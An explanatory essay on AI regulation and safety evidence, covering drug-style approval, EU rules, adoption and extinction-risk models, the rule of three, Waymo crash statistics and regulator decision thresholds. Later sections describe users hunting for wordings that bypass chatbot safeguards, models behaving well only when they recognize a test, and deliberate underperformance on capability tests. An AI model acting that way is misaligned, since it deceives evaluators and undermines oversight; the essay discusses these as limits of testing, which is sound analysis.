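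The regulator's veto gives companies a reason to produce information. A company would otherwise stop testing once it was satisfied, but a regulator with a higher standard makes it continue, and other researchers can learn from the results. Drug companies also have a reason to behave well, because they earn most from their newest products and so will keep needing the regulator's approval.

Approval can also create trust. A small hospital cannot check a diagnostic model itself, so it may refuse to buy one until a regulator has examined the evidence. Approval would then delay the model's launch but speed its adoption afterwards. Counting only delayed products leaves out this benefit.

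Carpenter finds that frontier AI fits this system poorly in several respects. A drug is a particular molecule, whereas developers can cheaply adapt an existing model into many new ones. The regulator may have too many products to examine properly if every adaptation needs approval, but a dangerous one can go unexamined if none does. Drug regulators also know where to look for harm, such as the liver, because researchers have spent a century learning how drugs hurt people. Nobody has comparable knowledge about AI, so officials would have to imagine new kinds of accident as well as estimate the probability of known ones.

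These difficulties would shrink if a few large companies dominated the industry, which Carpenter thinks possible because frontier models cost so much to develop. He also suggests that governments could try parts of approval regulation without creating a new agency, and that rules for AI may be easier to reverse than rules elsewhere. For instance, a government could require certain experiments for a few years before deciding whether it needs a veto.

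### Compliance, rivals and the European record

Rules can also discourage companies from developing a product at all. If compliance costs $500,000 regardless of a company's size, it takes 25% of the revenue of a start-up that earns $2 million a year, but only 0.025% of the revenue of a company that earns $2 billion. Large companies may even welcome a rule that their smaller competitors cannot afford. This is a serious objection to rules that cover everyone who uses AI, but a much weaker one to rules limited to frontier models, because small companies cannot spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model.

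In 2025 more than 30 founders and investors signed an open letter warning that the European Union's AI Act would discourage investment and leave Europe behind, according to the start-up site Vestbee. The signatories know their own businesses, but their warning is a prediction, and they have an interest in lighter rules. After the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, the formation of AI start-ups fell in the EU relative to the United States, although approvals of AI medical devices did not change significantly. None of the Act's duties applied yet, so if the Act caused the fall, it did so by changing what founders expected. An earlier European privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect in 2018. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025) shows that American investors then went from about 80 deals a month with European ventures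 to about 50, while their deals with American ventures rose. But European investors made fewer deals on both sides of the Atlantic, so the burden on European start-ups can't be the whole explanation.

Opponents of strict rules also fear that if one country holds back while a less careful one goes ahead, the careful country may lose income and influence without making the world any safer. How far this is true depends on what the rule restricts. A rule about which models companies may sell in Europe applies to American developers as well as European ones, so it may deprive Europeans of a model without giving foreign companies an advantage there. But a limit on training models binds only the developers that a government can reach. Their foreign rivals can use the time to catch up, though even then they gain nothing by being first to cause a disaster that harms everyone.

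By late 2026 researchers had measured few effects of AI rules on release dates, and their clearest findings concerned privacy law. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examines 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of the models in the EU and 7% in Britain. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of these 68 cases mainly to regulation, especially data protection law. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any releases, but the Act's rules for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months, and authorities could not yet enforce them.

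Most of these delays did not keep Europeans from the best model available. The one exception GovAI found was Claude 3 Opus, whose web version reached the EU 71 days late, although European developers could use the model from the start. In the first five months of 2026, the companies did not delay any public releases in the EU or Britain. Meanwhile, American export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two models, Fable and Mythos.

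Even a delay that a company blames on regulation may have another cause. The think tank CEPA reports that many European policymakers suspect American companies of holding products back to make a political point, while the companies say they are being prudent. GovAI's count also covers only language models, so it leaves out products such as OpenAI's video generator Sora, which was still unavailable in the EU and Britain in January 2025 after launching elsewhere (Fortune, 2025).

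Patent data are more reassuring. Tomić and Dragičević (2026), in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, compared European patenting before and after the GDPR, the European Green Deal and the AI Act. Patenting did not decline in absolute terms after any of them, and in AI the EU did better than the United States. They estimate that strict regulation explains only about 2% of the gap in research intensity between the EU and the United States. But the EU was subsidizing AI research at the same time, which may have hidden a negative effect of the AI Act. Patents also measure only inventions, so the data miss companies that were never founded and products that never reached users.

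Many developers seem to have barely reacted to the AI Act. Mojica-Hanke (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, searched more than five million records on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, and found just over 1,500 that mention the Act, or about three in 10,000. Some developers claimed to comply, and others passed the responsibility to their users. The Act may place little burden on most developers, or they may be ignoring it.

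### How slowly should a society adopt AI?

We can learn little from past drugs and privacy rules about a technology that might transform or wreck the economy. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) uses a theoretical model of such a technology and finds that society should adopt it slowly at first and faster later.

They imagine an economy with many sectors, each of which uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses. If it does, the disaster strikes at a random time, and some sectors that have adopted the technology cannot switch back. A sector should adopt it once

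extra output now > *p* × *λ* × *η* × *L*.

Here *p* is the current probability that a disaster will ever happen, *λ* is the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is going to happen, *η* is the probability that the sector cannot switch back, and *L* is the total loss if it can't.

In their example, *p* starts at 20%, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average to arrive. Each quiet year is mildly good news. After 20 of them, the probability has fallen to

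0.2 × *e*⁻¹ / (0.2 × *e*⁻¹ + 0.8) ≈ 8%.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that half the affected sectors could not switch back and that the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. If the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, their formula predicts that about 3% of sectors will adopt it within 20 years, 29% within 30 years, and all of them soon after 40. If it improves 1.8 points faster, full adoption takes almost 60 years. The faster-improving technology spreads more slowly because its misuse does more damage. Fast growth also makes the distant benefits so large that a short delay barely reduces the total.

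Supporters of permissionless innovation will object to the assumption that society learns about the danger equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. They think people learn mainly through use, which would make waiting less informative. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might speed up learning, though it might also raise the risk, and that the right values for their parameters are very uncertain. The result about faster growth also holds only if the possible damage is large, as Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) state in the published version. The economy they model also has no foreign rivals.

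Their model supports selective restrictions better than a general pause. Companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage, so the ideal remedy is a tax that varies by sector. A government that lacks the information to set such a tax can keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors for a time and let companies elsewhere decide when to adopt it. For example, translators might use a new AI system at once while power station operators wait.

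### Growth against the risk of extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how great a risk of human extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. In the simpler of two models, AI raises consumption by a fraction *g* each year but has a yearly chance *δ* of killing everyone. People should keep using it as long as

*δ* × *v* < *g*,

where *v* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts *v* at about 6 for Americans, who value a year of life at roughly $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year.

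Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, and *v*, the value of life relative to consumption, is 6. If the yearly risk is 1%, the risk times *v* is 6%, which is less than the growth rate, so people should continue. If the risk is 2%, the product is 12%, and they should stop at once. Even at 1% they should stop eventually, because people value their lives more as they grow richer, and *v* will reach 10, which makes the product equal to the growth rate.

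How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number called *risk aversion*. At a risk aversion of 1, people would use AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. At 2, they would stop after four and a half years, having raised consumption by 57% and accepted a 4% chance of extinction.

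In his second model, people decide once whether to use AI, and the whole risk of extinction comes immediately. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting. In the last column, AI makes people infinitely rich.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, and the death rate halves | Infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

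At a risk aversion of 2 or 3, infinite wealth justifies barely more risk than 10% growth does, because money can only improve a life so much. Longer lives justify far more risk, so the best argument for moving quickly is medical. That argument depends on AI producing cures that people would not otherwise get.

Jones calls his yearly risk figures "completely made up", and he doesn't claim to settle whether anyone should stop developing AI. He also notes that many people think a risk of extinction is worse than an equal risk of death for each individual, which would lower the acceptable risk.

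More importantly, his models leave out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. If AI would cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, delaying it by a year would lead to roughly 40 million more deaths in a population of eight billion. Counting only the lives of people now alive, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than half a percentage point. Waiting is therefore reasonable if a year of research would remove a substantial danger, but not if nobody would learn anything in that time.

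### Can cheap safeguards avoid the trade-off?

The legal scholar Maarten Herbosch, in *Beyond the False Dichotomy*, argues that governments do not have to choose between safety and innovation. He criticizes both the AI Act, whose broad requirements he thinks restrict developers without helping victims much, and a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws in the United States. The House of Representatives passed that ban in 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Herbosch instead wants narrow procedural rules that make existing law work, such as requirements to document how a system performs and to share information with regulators.

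Suppose a company's software rejects a job applicant because of her race. Discrimination law already forbids this, but she may not know that software made the decision, and she can't easily prove why it rejected her. Illinois now requires employers to tell applicants when they use AI. If the company must also keep records of how it tested the software, she has a realistic chance of proving her case. Such rules are much less burdensome than limits on what developers may build.

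These rules are also a useful correction to permissionless innovation, and anyone who wants to permit by default should support them. Thierer, Castro and McLaughlin rely partly on courts to deal with harm after it happens, and courts cannot do that if nobody can establish what went wrong. Robotaxi companies could likewise publish the mileage that outsiders need to calculate crash rates.

Herbosch tests his proposal on liability and discrimination law, where the victim can usually go to court. But no company could pay the damages after an epidemic that killed millions. He does recommend closer monitoring of the most advanced systems and some narrow limits on what developers may do, but accepts that such limits restrict innovation more than paperwork does.

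He names his approach after the Pareto principle, a rule of thumb that a small part of the effort often produces most of the result. The rule can mislead when a few accidents cause most of the harm. Suppose that without safeguards there would be 100 accidents, of which 99 would injure ten people each and one would injure a million. Cheap safeguards that prevented 80 of the small accidents would reduce accidents by 80% but injuries by less than 0.1%.

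If tests of whether a frontier model could help someone build weapons are inconclusive, good records would help a regulator identify the experiment most likely to resolve the doubt. Until someone runs it, either users go without the model or the public bears the risk.

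## What limited data can and cannot show

An experiment can settle a dispute about safety only if it includes enough trials and the trials resemble real use. Developers of self-driving cars have mostly struggled to run enough trials, because fatal crashes are rare. Developers of frontier models can run a million tests overnight, but they don't know whether any of them resemble what a determined criminal will try.

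### The rule of three

A system that has never failed may be perfect, or it may have been lucky. Suppose it has the same small chance *p* of failing in every trial, and the trials do not affect one another. Its chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is very close to *e*⁻ⁿᵖ. Statisticians conventionally reject any value of *p* that would produce such a good record less than 5% of the time. The highest value they can't reject is the one that makes *e*⁻ⁿᵖ equal to 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this means

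*np* ≈ 3, or *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Under the statistical *rule of three*, a surgeon who has performed 300 operations without a death can claim, with 95% confidence, that the risk of death is no more than one in 100. The same record is far too short to support a claim of one in 1,000.

In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

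Even then, the cars would only have shown that they were no worse than human drivers. Proving an improvement of a given size takes much longer, because the number of deaths varies by chance. Over a distance in which people would cause 100 deaths, cars that are 20% safer would cause 80 on average, but chance could easily make it 70 or 90. Detecting an improvement half as large takes roughly four times as many miles.

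| What the miles have to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than for human drivers, if it is in fact 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

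Over the 11 billion miles in the last row, cars that really are 20% safer have an 80% chance of passing the test. With only 5 billion miles, half of them would fail, and a regulator who relied on the test would wrongly ban them. Kalra and Paddock found that if the cars were only 5% safer, the test would take 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years for the fleet of 100. Large improvements are much easier to prove. If the cars killed 80% fewer people than human drivers do, about 580 million miles would probably be enough to show that they were safer.

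Specialists in aircraft software had faced the same problem by 1993, when Ricky Butler and George Finelli, and separately Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, concluded that testing alone could not demonstrate the reliability expected of the most critical software. By the rule of three, showing that software meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours takes three billion hours without such a failure. A thousand computers running day and night would need about 340 years. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, was disappointed that Kalra and Paddock mentioned neither paper, but he thought their calculations were sound.

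### What engineers know before the first mile

The rule of three gives the probability that a dangerous car would drive this far without a death, which is different from the probability that the car is safe. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 self-driving car designs, 100 are a hundred times safer than human drivers and 900 are very slightly more dangerous. If each design drives 275 million miles, about 97 of the safe designs and 45 of the dangerous ones will have no deaths. A regulator who picks a design with a clean record at random will therefore get a safe one only 68% of the time, even though every such design passes at 95% confidence under the rule of three.

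To find the probability that a car is safe, the regulator needs a starting estimate, which statisticians call a *prior*. The regulator then uses Bayesian inference to update the prior as the miles accumulate. But a full prior assigns a probability to every possible death rate, and nobody has good grounds for so much detail. When there are few deaths or none, the invented details can determine the result.

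In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, such as "I am 90% sure that the developer met its goal," instead of inventing a full prior. Many priors are consistent with that belief, and the assessor uses the one that gives the least confidence in the car after the test.

In an example from Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, a developer aims to make its cars a hundred times safer than human drivers. The assessor is 90% sure that it has succeeded and wants to be 95% sure that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. The least favorable prior puts the other 10% on a death rate just above the human one, since cars that are only slightly too dangerous are the hardest to catch. It also assumes that if the developer met its goal, it only just did so. After 69 million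 miles, cars that met the goal would have a clean record 99% of the time, and cars just worse than human drivers would have one 47% of the time. If there have been no deaths, the probability that the cars are safe enough is now

0.9 × 0.99 / (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.47) ≈ 95%.

So 69 million miles are enough, a quarter of what Kalra and Paddock required. But an assessor who starts out only 10% sure that the developer succeeded needs 476 million. By the same formula, an assessor who starts out 50% sure needs about 273 million, almost exactly the rule-of-three figure.

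*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) suggests that the initial 90% could be based on simple backup systems, such as one that only brings the car to a safe stop. Engineers can check such a system with ordinary methods, which they cannot yet do for the neural networks that drive the car. They can also look at what fraction of similar systems, checked in a similar way, later turned out to have no dangerous faults. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor who worked on the method defends it by arguing that nobody would develop a car without abundant precautions, so it is unrealistic to treat its miles as the only evidence of its safety.

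A developer who needs only 69 million miles has assumed most of what it wants to prove. The engineering had already made the assessor 90% confident, and the miles raised that to 95%. Zhao and colleagues accept that nobody has yet worked out how to justify prior beliefs strong enough for the safety levels people want from self-driving cars.

In the same example, one death would raise the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The assessor said they were 90% sure the developer had met its goal, but not how far the cars might exceed it. One prior consistent with that belief is that cars which met the goal are almost perfect and would kill one person in a million billion miles. Under that prior, a death is strong evidence that the developer missed its goal, and it takes an enormous number of further miles to outweigh that evidence. An assessor with good reason to rule out near-perfection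 would need far fewer miles after a death.

### When a mile is not a mile

All these calculations assume that the car and its surroundings stay the same and that each mile is a separate trial. In practice, developers update their software continually. Zhao and colleagues fitted eight standard models of software improvement to 51 months of Waymo's road tests, in which the software handed control to a human driver 528 times. The better models estimated a typical distance of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next handover. But Zhao and colleagues warn against using such trends to judge safety, because the latest update could have made the car far more dangerous without affecting the trend until the next failure.

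Test miles can also be unrepresentative. A million miles in a dry summer reveal little about how a car drives on ice, however many separate trials they contain. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, examine what happens when an assessor suspects that failures come in clusters, as they might if a car makes one mistake after another when the weather suddenly turns bad. If the assessor has too little confidence in the car to begin with, a long enough clean record will eventually lower that confidence, because a very long run without failure is also what one would expect from a mediocre car that has not yet left easy conditions.

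Missing detail is another problem. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that checks a car's planned movements and either allows each one or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. If it has never failed, an assessor loses nothing by using a log that doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of failure.

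After a failure, it can matter a great deal whether an assessor considers the type of mistake. In one illustration, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then a single mistake. An assessor who ignores the type of mistake needs roughly ten billion more correct decisions to regain their earlier confidence, while one who considers it needs about ten trillion. An assessor who thinks it possible that a good monitor would never make that type of mistake can't regain that confidence at all. A cautious analysis can therefore still produce an overconfident answer if the records don't specify the type of mistake.

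Better records take work because, when the car brakes and nobody gets hurt, engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking before they can say whether the monitor was right. Salako and Muhammad add that their results hold only between major software updates or changes of environment.

### The robotaxi record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes on ordinary streets, regardless of fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from the crash reductions Waymo published, and the intervals assume that the human figures are exact.

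| Crashes involving | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag going off in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

Waymo has had only three serious crashes, so the interval for them is wide, but even its lower end is a far larger improvement than the 10% that Kalra and Groves considered in *The Enemy of Good*. More data have mainly made the estimate more certain. An early comparison, which *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites, had already found 80% fewer injury crashes after 7.1 million miles.

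The reductions are at least as large for people outside the car. Injury crashes were 93% lower for pedestrians, 86% lower for cyclists and 82% lower for motorcyclists. The outcome Koopman feared, a fleet that saves its passengers at the expense of pedestrians, has not happened in these cities. Waymo's smallest reduction was in rear-end collisions, where injury crashes were 48% lower.

The human figures need more scrutiny than Waymo's own. American rules require operators to report even very minor collisions, but human drivers often don't tell the police about theirs. Waymo therefore assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported and raises the benchmark accordingly. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the adjustment. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious crashes, though it leaves a crash out of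 its own count until it can obtain the police report. If three more Waymo crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction in serious crashes would still be 90%.

Waymo also weights the benchmark toward the neighborhoods where its taxis drive most, which addresses much of the concern that robotaxis keep to easy streets. It cannot adjust for the time of day, and none of the five areas has much snow. The benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, so beating it does not prove that the software drives better than a sober person in a new car. Insurance claims offer some evidence on how much the newer cars matter. In a study of 25 million miles by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, Waymo's taxis led to 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars built between 2018 and 2021. Little of the improvement can therefore come from newer vehicles, the risk subsidy that Koopman and Widen described.

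Waymo has an obvious interest in these results, although it bases them on reports it must file with the federal regulator and lets anyone download the data. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) supports Waymo's results. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that, in four of the five areas, the cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind that a person would typically report to the police. The institute's president concluded that "on a limited scale, these driverless cars are safer than human drivers". The institute also wants the government to improve its system for monitoring these cars.

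Some crashes fall outside Waymo's comparison. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes over seven months that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In one, an SUV tried to drive around a Waymo on a freeway and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two of the truck's passengers complained of back pain. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where it has driven too little to support firm conclusions. It also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the taxi, because police records of human crashes do not include such vehicles either. This makes the comparison of rates fair, but it misses any harm robotaxis cause by confusing nearby drivers.

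### Too few deaths to judge

Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths, because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. At the 2013 national rate, people driving 271.3 million miles would cause about three deaths. The rule of three requires 275 million miles without a death, so even driving that distance with no deaths would fall just short. The national rate is also an imperfect benchmark, because it includes freeways and country roads.

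Deaths may well have fallen as much as serious injuries, but the injury data can't establish this because fatal crashes can happen in different ways from crashes that only injure people. For example, a rare fault that made a car hit pedestrians at full speed could increase deaths but would barely change the total number of injuries.

Waymo has tried to fill the gap with simulation. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and put their software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence that the software doesn't make the human mistakes that cause fatal crashes. But human drivers had caused every crash in the set, so the simulation could not reveal mistakes that only a computer would make.

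The record is also weaker evidence about the newest software, because Waymo pools the results of every version. Suppose a new version has driven ten million miles. Human drivers would have about 38 injury crashes over that distance, so it would soon be clear if the new version were no better. But they would have only about two serious crashes, and a version with the same rate would have a 12% chance of having none.

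*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, January 2026) took a more skeptical view of the whole industry. The claim in its title still holds for deaths and for companies that don't publish their mileage, but it is hard to defend for injuries in the cities where Waymo operates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* gets around the lack of mileage data by comparing the mix of crash types, which it can do for every company that reports to the regulator. But this comparison can't show how often a fleet crashes, because a fleet with ten times as many crashes of every type would have the same mix.

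### Why tests show less about frontier models

Testers can apply the rule of three to a chatbot too. If it refuses all of 3,000 requests for help with making poison, they can say with 95% confidence that it answers no more than one such request in 1,000. This holds only if they drew the 3,000 at random from the requests that people will send. Testers usually write the requests themselves, before they know who will use the chatbot or how. If they reworded the same 30 questions a hundred times each, they may have closer to 30 independent trials than 3,000, which would raise the limit to about one in ten.

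Users also adapt, which is the greatest difference from driving. People who want forbidden help from a chatbot search for wording that gets past its safeguards, whereas pedestrians do not search for situations in which a car will fail to stop. Suppose one wording in 100,000 works. A test of 3,000 random wordings has a 3% chance of finding one, but a program that tries 100,000 has a 63% chance. Once someone posts a working wording online, other users can start with it, and the safeguards fail almost every time for them even though the model has not changed.

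Tests of dangerous abilities have a different weakness: they can miss abilities a model has. A model that designs a working weapon in a test clearly has the ability, but one that fails may have had poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools. After release, thousands of people will try to get more out of the model, and if the developer has published the weights, they can also retrain it.

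Trials with human volunteers help, but they are small. Suppose 100 novices try to complete a harmless substitute for making a virus, with a model's help, and none succeeds. By the rule of three, the true success rate could still be as high as 3%. If 1,000 people with bad intentions had the same help, as many as 30 could succeed. A trial of this size could reveal a high success rate, but it could not rule out a lower rate that might still lead to catastrophe.

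### When the model recognizes the test

The rule of three also assumes that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use. Volkswagen once sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only during those tests. The cars could have passed any number of them. Researchers found the difference by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads.

Something similar can happen with a frontier model, even if nobody intends it. A model may learn in training to answer carefully when a prompt looks like a test, and Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 that models are getting better at spotting such prompts.

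Suppose a model recognizes a fraction *d* of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only the rest say anything about its behavior in real use, so after *n* tests without a failure the limit becomes

3 / [*n* × (1 − *d*)].

With 30,000 tests and no recognition, the limit on the failure rate is one in 10,000. If the model recognizes 90% of the tests (*d* = 90%), the limit is one in 1,000, and if it recognizes all of them, there is no limit. Running ten times as many tests would make up for a *d* of 90%, but only if the testers knew *d*. They could try to estimate it by asking the model whether it is in a test, though it may respond to cues it doesn't report. Making tests more realistic lowers *d*. Developers can also sample what the model does for real users, much as the researchers did with Volkswagen's cars, but only once people are already using it.

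### Where more data would help

Waymo will eventually have driven enough miles to show whether its taxis kill fewer people than human drivers do. If they cause 80% fewer deaths than the national average, the company needs roughly 300 million more miles to have a good chance of showing it. Understanding AI estimates that Waymo drove more than 100 million miles in the seven months it reviewed, so the company should cover the 300 million in about two years even if its monthly mileage stops growing. Testing a diagnostic model on more cases would likewise show whether it outperforms a hospital's doctors, provided the cases resemble the hospital's own patients.

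More miles of driving do much less to rule out a shared flaw that appears only in conditions the fleet has not yet encountered. A regulator would learn more about that danger by checking the cars' backup systems.

Frontier models have been in wide use for about four years without causing a catastrophe. If each year counts as a trial, that record is compatible with a yearly risk of up to 53%. Lowering that limit to one in two million, the ceiling that follows from the nuclear safety goal, would take about six million years without a catastrophe. The models also change every few months, so the four years are not repeated trials of the same system.

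Evidence about how a catastrophe would happen is more useful than a count of years without one. Testers can identify a step that every route to a biological weapon requires, then check whether the model can help novices complete it when specialists do their best to draw out its abilities. If it can't, a regulator learns more from that result than from a million refused requests, because the result doesn't depend on the safeguards working. The testers would have to make sure that the model was not deliberately underperforming, and repeat the test whenever someone improved the model or the tools used with it.

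## How unequal the two kinds of mistake are

A regulator has to allow or block a system even when the evidence is poor, and either decision may be wrong. Radar operators had the same problem when a faint blip could be a bomber or a flock of geese. Engineers and psychologists developed *signal detection theory* to deal with such cases. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) uses it to work out how much evidence of danger a regulator should require before stepping in.

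Suppose testers can summarize everything they know about a new AI system in one danger score. Harmless systems score 0 on average and harmful ones score higher, but chance typically moves individual scores up or down by about one point. The distance between the two averages, measured in these typical deviations, is *d′* (pronounced "d-prime"), and it shows how well the evidence separates the two groups. A randomly chosen harmful system will outscore a randomly chosen harmless one 76% of the time if *d′* is 1 and 98% of the time if *d′* is 3, compared with 50% by chance.

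The regulator picks a cutoff and intervenes whenever a system scores above it. A lower cutoff stops more harmful systems but also more harmless ones. To choose between cutoffs, the regulator needs the *likelihood ratio* of a score, which is how many times likelier that score is for a harmful system than for a harmless one. With a *d′* of 1, a score of 2 is about 4.5 times likelier for a harmful system, while a score of 0 is only 0.6 times as likely. The regulator keeps the expected cost of its mistakes as low as possible by intervening when

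likelihood ratio > [P(harmless) / P(harmful)] × [net cost of a wrongful ban / net cost of a wrongful permission].

P(harmless) and P(harmful) are the probabilities the regulator assigns before seeing the score, so their ratio is the prior odds that the system is harmless. The net cost of a wrongful ban is how much worse off people are if the regulator blocks a harmless system instead of allowing it. The net cost of a wrongful permission is how much worse off they are if the regulator allows a harmful system instead of blocking it.

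The harm from each kind of mistake is a net figure because precautions can do harm too. Kaivanto's example is the phase-out of CFCs, the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer. Some of the replacements were toxic to laboratory animals, and some cost many times more, which slowed the spread of refrigerators in poorer countries. The phase-out would have caused these harms even if CFCs had been safe. They therefore increase the net harm of a wrongful ban and reduce that of a wrongful permission, and both changes make intervention harder to justify.

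### A hundred to one

Suppose a wrongful permission is 100 times as costly as a wrongful ban. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, the best cutoff is

*d′*/2 + ln(prior odds × cost ratio) / *d′*,

where ln is the natural logarithm, the prior odds are those that the system is harmless, and the cost ratio is 1/100. With even odds and a *d′* of 1, this gives 0.5 + ln(0.01), or about −4.1. The table compares this case with three others.

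| Chance of harm before testing | *d′* | Cutoff | Harmless systems blocked | Harmful systems blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | −4.1 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 1% | 1 | 0.49 | 31% | 70% |
| 50% | 3 | −0.04 | 51% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 3 | 1.5 | 7% | 93% |

If a system is as likely to be harmful as harmless before testing, and the evidence is weak, only about one harmless system in 50,000 would score low enough to escape a ban, so the regulator might as well skip the test. If the chance of harm before testing is 1%, the same test becomes useful with the two mistakes weighted as before, because the lower chance of harm almost exactly offsets the greater weight on wrongful permission. The regulator then permits most harmless systems, but also nearly a third of the harmful ones.

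Better evidence still helps when the odds are bad. At even odds, raising *d′* from 1 to 3 lets the regulator approve almost half of the harmless systems while approving only about one in 800 of the harmful ones.

Scarce data don't always call for caution, because the regulator then has to go by the prior odds and the relative sizes of the possible loss and gain, and these can favor either blocking or permitting. If the possible loss is 100 times the possible gain, the break-even chance of harm is 1/101, or about 1%. The same arithmetic gave the 29% for the self-driving fleet, where the possible loss was only 2.5 times the possible gain. Suppose the ratio is 100 to one and the evidence is nearly worthless, with a *d′* of 0.1. At a 2% chance of harm, the cutoff is about −7 and the regulator blocks everything, while at 0.5% the cutoff is about +7 and it permits everything.

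A ban is not justified if the possible loss is vast but improbable enough, or moderately probable but small. Someone who argues for caution therefore has to defend an estimate of both the probability of the loss and its size.

They also have to say which precaution they mean. If a filter on a chatbot would stop most of the misuse, the same weak evidence could justify requiring the filter without justifying a ban. Kaivanto proposes that the regulator identify every measure or combination of measures that passes the test, then adopt the one whose benefits most exceed its costs.

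### Red, amber and green

Kaivanto compares the possible results to a traffic light. The light is red when the cutoff is so low that the regulator would intervene after almost any test result, which he identifies with the weak precautionary principle. It is green when the cutoff is so high that almost no result would make the regulator intervene, which he identifies with the weak innovation principle. Between these two ends of the same rule, the light is amber, and the regulator should wait and monitor.

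The width of the amber zone depends on *d′*, how well the evidence separates harmful systems from harmless ones. Suppose a regulator intervenes at once if fewer than 0.4% of harmless systems could score low enough to change its mind, which is close to the tolerance in one of Kaivanto's illustrations. With a *d′* of 1, the light turns red when the expected loss from permission (the chance of harm times the loss it would cause) reaches about 23 times the expected loss from a ban. The threshold is about 260,000 times with a *d′* of 3, and 1.3 times with a *d′* of 0.1.

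This may partly explain why the argument about AI is so bitter. People who distrust the tests, or the companies that run them, are in effect setting *d′* to zero. The amber zone then disappears, and two people who differ only slightly about how bad each kind of mistake is can end up with one demanding a ban and the other complete freedom. Kaivanto expects this kind of polarization wherever the public stops trusting science.

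The amber light has less support than the other two because the rule describes a single decision, and any score falls on one side of the cutoff or the other. Waiting makes sense only if better evidence is coming and the regulator can undo the harm done in the meantime.

### Sandboxes

A *regulatory sandbox* is a supervised trial of a new product on real customers. The trial is limited in time and scale, and often comes with a temporary exemption from some rules. Britain's financial regulator popularized the idea in 2016, and by 2024 there were 142 active sandboxes worldwide, according to a count Kaivanto cites. Most trials last about six months. In 2024 the British medicines regulator opened a sandbox for AI medical devices.

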